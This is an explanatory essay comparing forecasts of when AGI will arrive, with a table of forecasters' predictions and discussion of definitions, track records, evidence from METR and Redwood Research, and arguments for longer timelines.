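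At the other extreme, experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median date of 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), compares the institute's definition of AGI with those of other forecasters. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform professionals in the top 10% on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost.

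| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What would arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | November 2026 | AI that does what most people can do cognitively | 65% before 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
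| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI", which passes a fixed list of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system", with harder tests | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than top-tenth professionals at most non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |

### How much of the disagreement is about definitions?

Some of the difference between forecasts certainly comes from how they define general intelligence. Metaculus users put their two versions of general AI four years apart, and Legg puts minimal and full AGI three to six years apart. These gaps come from the definitions alone, because the same people are looking at the same evidence. Mowshowitz adds that people who discuss timelines may mean the date when AI changes the physical world, or when humans can no longer control the outcome, rather than when AI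 reaches some level of ability.

Differing definitions can't explain the gap between the forecasts of the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. The AI Futures Project forecasts an AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks, which would easily meet the institute's performance standard unless it cost too much to run. Yet the project gives such an AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the experts' median for AGI is 2050. The gap is even larger than 22 years, because that median assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which the experts gave only an 80% chance. They therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, or roughly 40%.

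Part of the gap is due to timing. The institute finished its survey on 11 May, before OpenAI's unit distance result, METR's report and the Riemann proof. If the experts answered again today, their median would probably be earlier, but only a very large revision would bring it to 2027. Most of the gap must therefore come from how the two groups weigh the evidence, including evidence on whether AI research will keep accelerating and whether success on checkable tasks carries over to ordinary work.

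### What do the track records show?

Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, according to Understanding AI. The Riemann proof came about six weeks before that deadline. A single miss doesn't discredit the forecasters, but it is evidence in favour of people who gave a higher probability. Metaculus users gave 58% on *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, according to a copy of the page from January 2025. If the chance was the same each year, that implies about 44% by the end of 2026, so the outcome was more than four times as likely under their forecast as under the superforecasters'.

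The question's wording also matters. A stricter question, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), required the AI to work alone and the result to be published in a peer-reviewed journal. In mid-2025, the median prediction of its 16 forecasters was July 2036. Alpöge's proof meets neither condition.

Other forecasts also appear to have underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a similar underestimate in software engineering. Its author had expected AIs' time horizon to be about 4 times as long on tasks that are cheap and easy to check as on METR's tasks, and now thinks it is about 20 times as long.

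All these mistakes concern problems with checkable answers, where reasoning training works best. They are good reasons to expect faster progress on such problems than experts predict, but weaker reasons to bring forward the institute's 2050 median, which depends heavily on work that is hard to check. METR's report is more relevant to that date because it measured how fast AI was improving AI research. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold, which had less than a 4% chance in Kokotajlo's model.

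Metaculus seems to be an exception, since its date for "weakly general AI" moved later between August 2025 and July 2026. But the remaining wait can still have shortened, since a date that slips by six months over eleven months is five months closer. The date can also slip while models improve if nobody arranges the tests the question requires, which include passing for human in conversation and learning an old video game.

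Optimists also have a poor record. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would replace radiologists within about five years. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which was wrong for code in general. *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" but does not define AGI. Lee notes that the report scored its ten predictions from the previous year as two correct, five partly correct and three wrong.

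The AI 2027 scenario is harder to grade. In one assessment, its authors put progress at 65% of the predicted pace, but Second Thoughts objects that this figure mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centres. The boost to AI research was only 17% of what they had predicted. In November, however, Lifland and colleagues concluded that the boost at Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario. The boost may have grown that quickly, but such a large swing also suggests that nobody can measure it reliably yet.

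We can't settle the matter by asking who usually forecasts best. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored superforecasters and subject experts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and found that they did equally well overall. Skill at short-term questions also may not carry over to unusual ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now match the best humans on ordinary questions, but that about a year ago they did significantly worse when a question began with an "if". A forecast for 2050 differs from an ordinary question much more than a question with an "if" does.

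### The case for long timelines

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the best recent evidence that AGI is further away. Benchmarks favour tasks that software can mark, which are less messy than real work. New data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI show that models complete much shorter tasks in practice than METR's chart suggests. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could do at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than METR's trend or AI 2027 predicted, so the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening.

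A widening gap between benchmarks and real tasks would delay a forecast much more than a constant one. Suppose benchmark horizons double every four months. If horizons on real tasks are always a third as long, they stay about six months behind. But if they double only every eight months, going from one hour to a month of work (about 167 hours) takes five years instead of two and a half.

There are also older arguments for long forecasts. One is that models need more practice than people do. Another is that driving looked like a routine task, yet after many years and huge amounts of human labour, self-driving cars still work only in limited areas. If driving was this hard, science or management should be harder. A third is that deployment is slow. One superforecaster, in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, compares AI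 to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because driverless cars have to win approval city by city. Slow deployment supports long forecasts for AI's economic effects more than for its abilities.

One sceptic took the conclusion to an extreme, writing in 2025 that the chance of AGI by 2032 was below 0.1%, where AGI meant a system that thinks, plans and learns like a human from no more data than a human needs. Three independent obstacles, each with only a 10% chance of being overcome by 2032, could produce a figure that low. But the obstacles probably aren't independent, because faster AI research could help with all three. Tiny probabilities are also easy to get wrong. Mowshowitz describes Claude giving a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis a 0.05% chance within a 40-day window and calling anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated".

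Someone who starts with a probability of 0.1% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1,000 to reach even odds, so the sceptic's conclusion depends almost entirely on their starting probability and their definition of AGI. That definition may also be stricter than automation requires. A system that learns less efficiently than a person can still do the person's job if it is much faster and cheaper and somebody can supply the data.

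Naam's evidence is harder to answer. Redwood Research also finds that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are shorter than on METR's tasks, but by a factor of two or three, and it sees no sign that the gap is growing rapidly. The two analyses may cover different companies or success rates. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic because the company hasn't released comparable figures, while METR's report covers only Anthropic. So the best recent evidence for short timelines and the best evidence against them come from different companies. Both could be right if Anthropic's research is accelerating faster than its competitors' or if its index overstates the improvement.

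### Who has said what would change their mind?

A forecaster who names a test in advance can't explain away the result as easily. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of AI safety, used the Riemann Hypothesis as such a test. In December 2024 he told people to imagine how they would feel if an AI had just proved it, and to feel that way already, since the news would predictably come. The mathematician Daniel Litt lost a bet against a proof by the end of 2026, which paid his opponent $200.

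The AI Futures Project says which observations its model depends on, and it has moved its dates both earlier and later. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027 without giving milestones along the way. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to supply them by describing the progress needed for the prediction to come true, and it explains why the prediction probably won't.

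In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus declared in November 2025 that AGI would not arrive during Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. He cited the fact that Kokotajlo had pushed his forecast later, but Kokotajlo has since moved it earlier again. Marcus's claim is still open and has a clear deadline, though people will need to agree on what counts as AGI.

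A commenter on *AI 2027* has offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines, but admits that the bet won't appeal to anyone who expects doom or utopia soon after AGI. Even a precise forecast can be hard to bet on. Astral Codex Ten gave a 25% chance that AI would be intelligent enough by 2027 to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. When readers tried to arrange a bet on when AI would actually take over half of those jobs, they first had to negotiate what "knowledge work" meant and whether jobs that don't exist yet would count.
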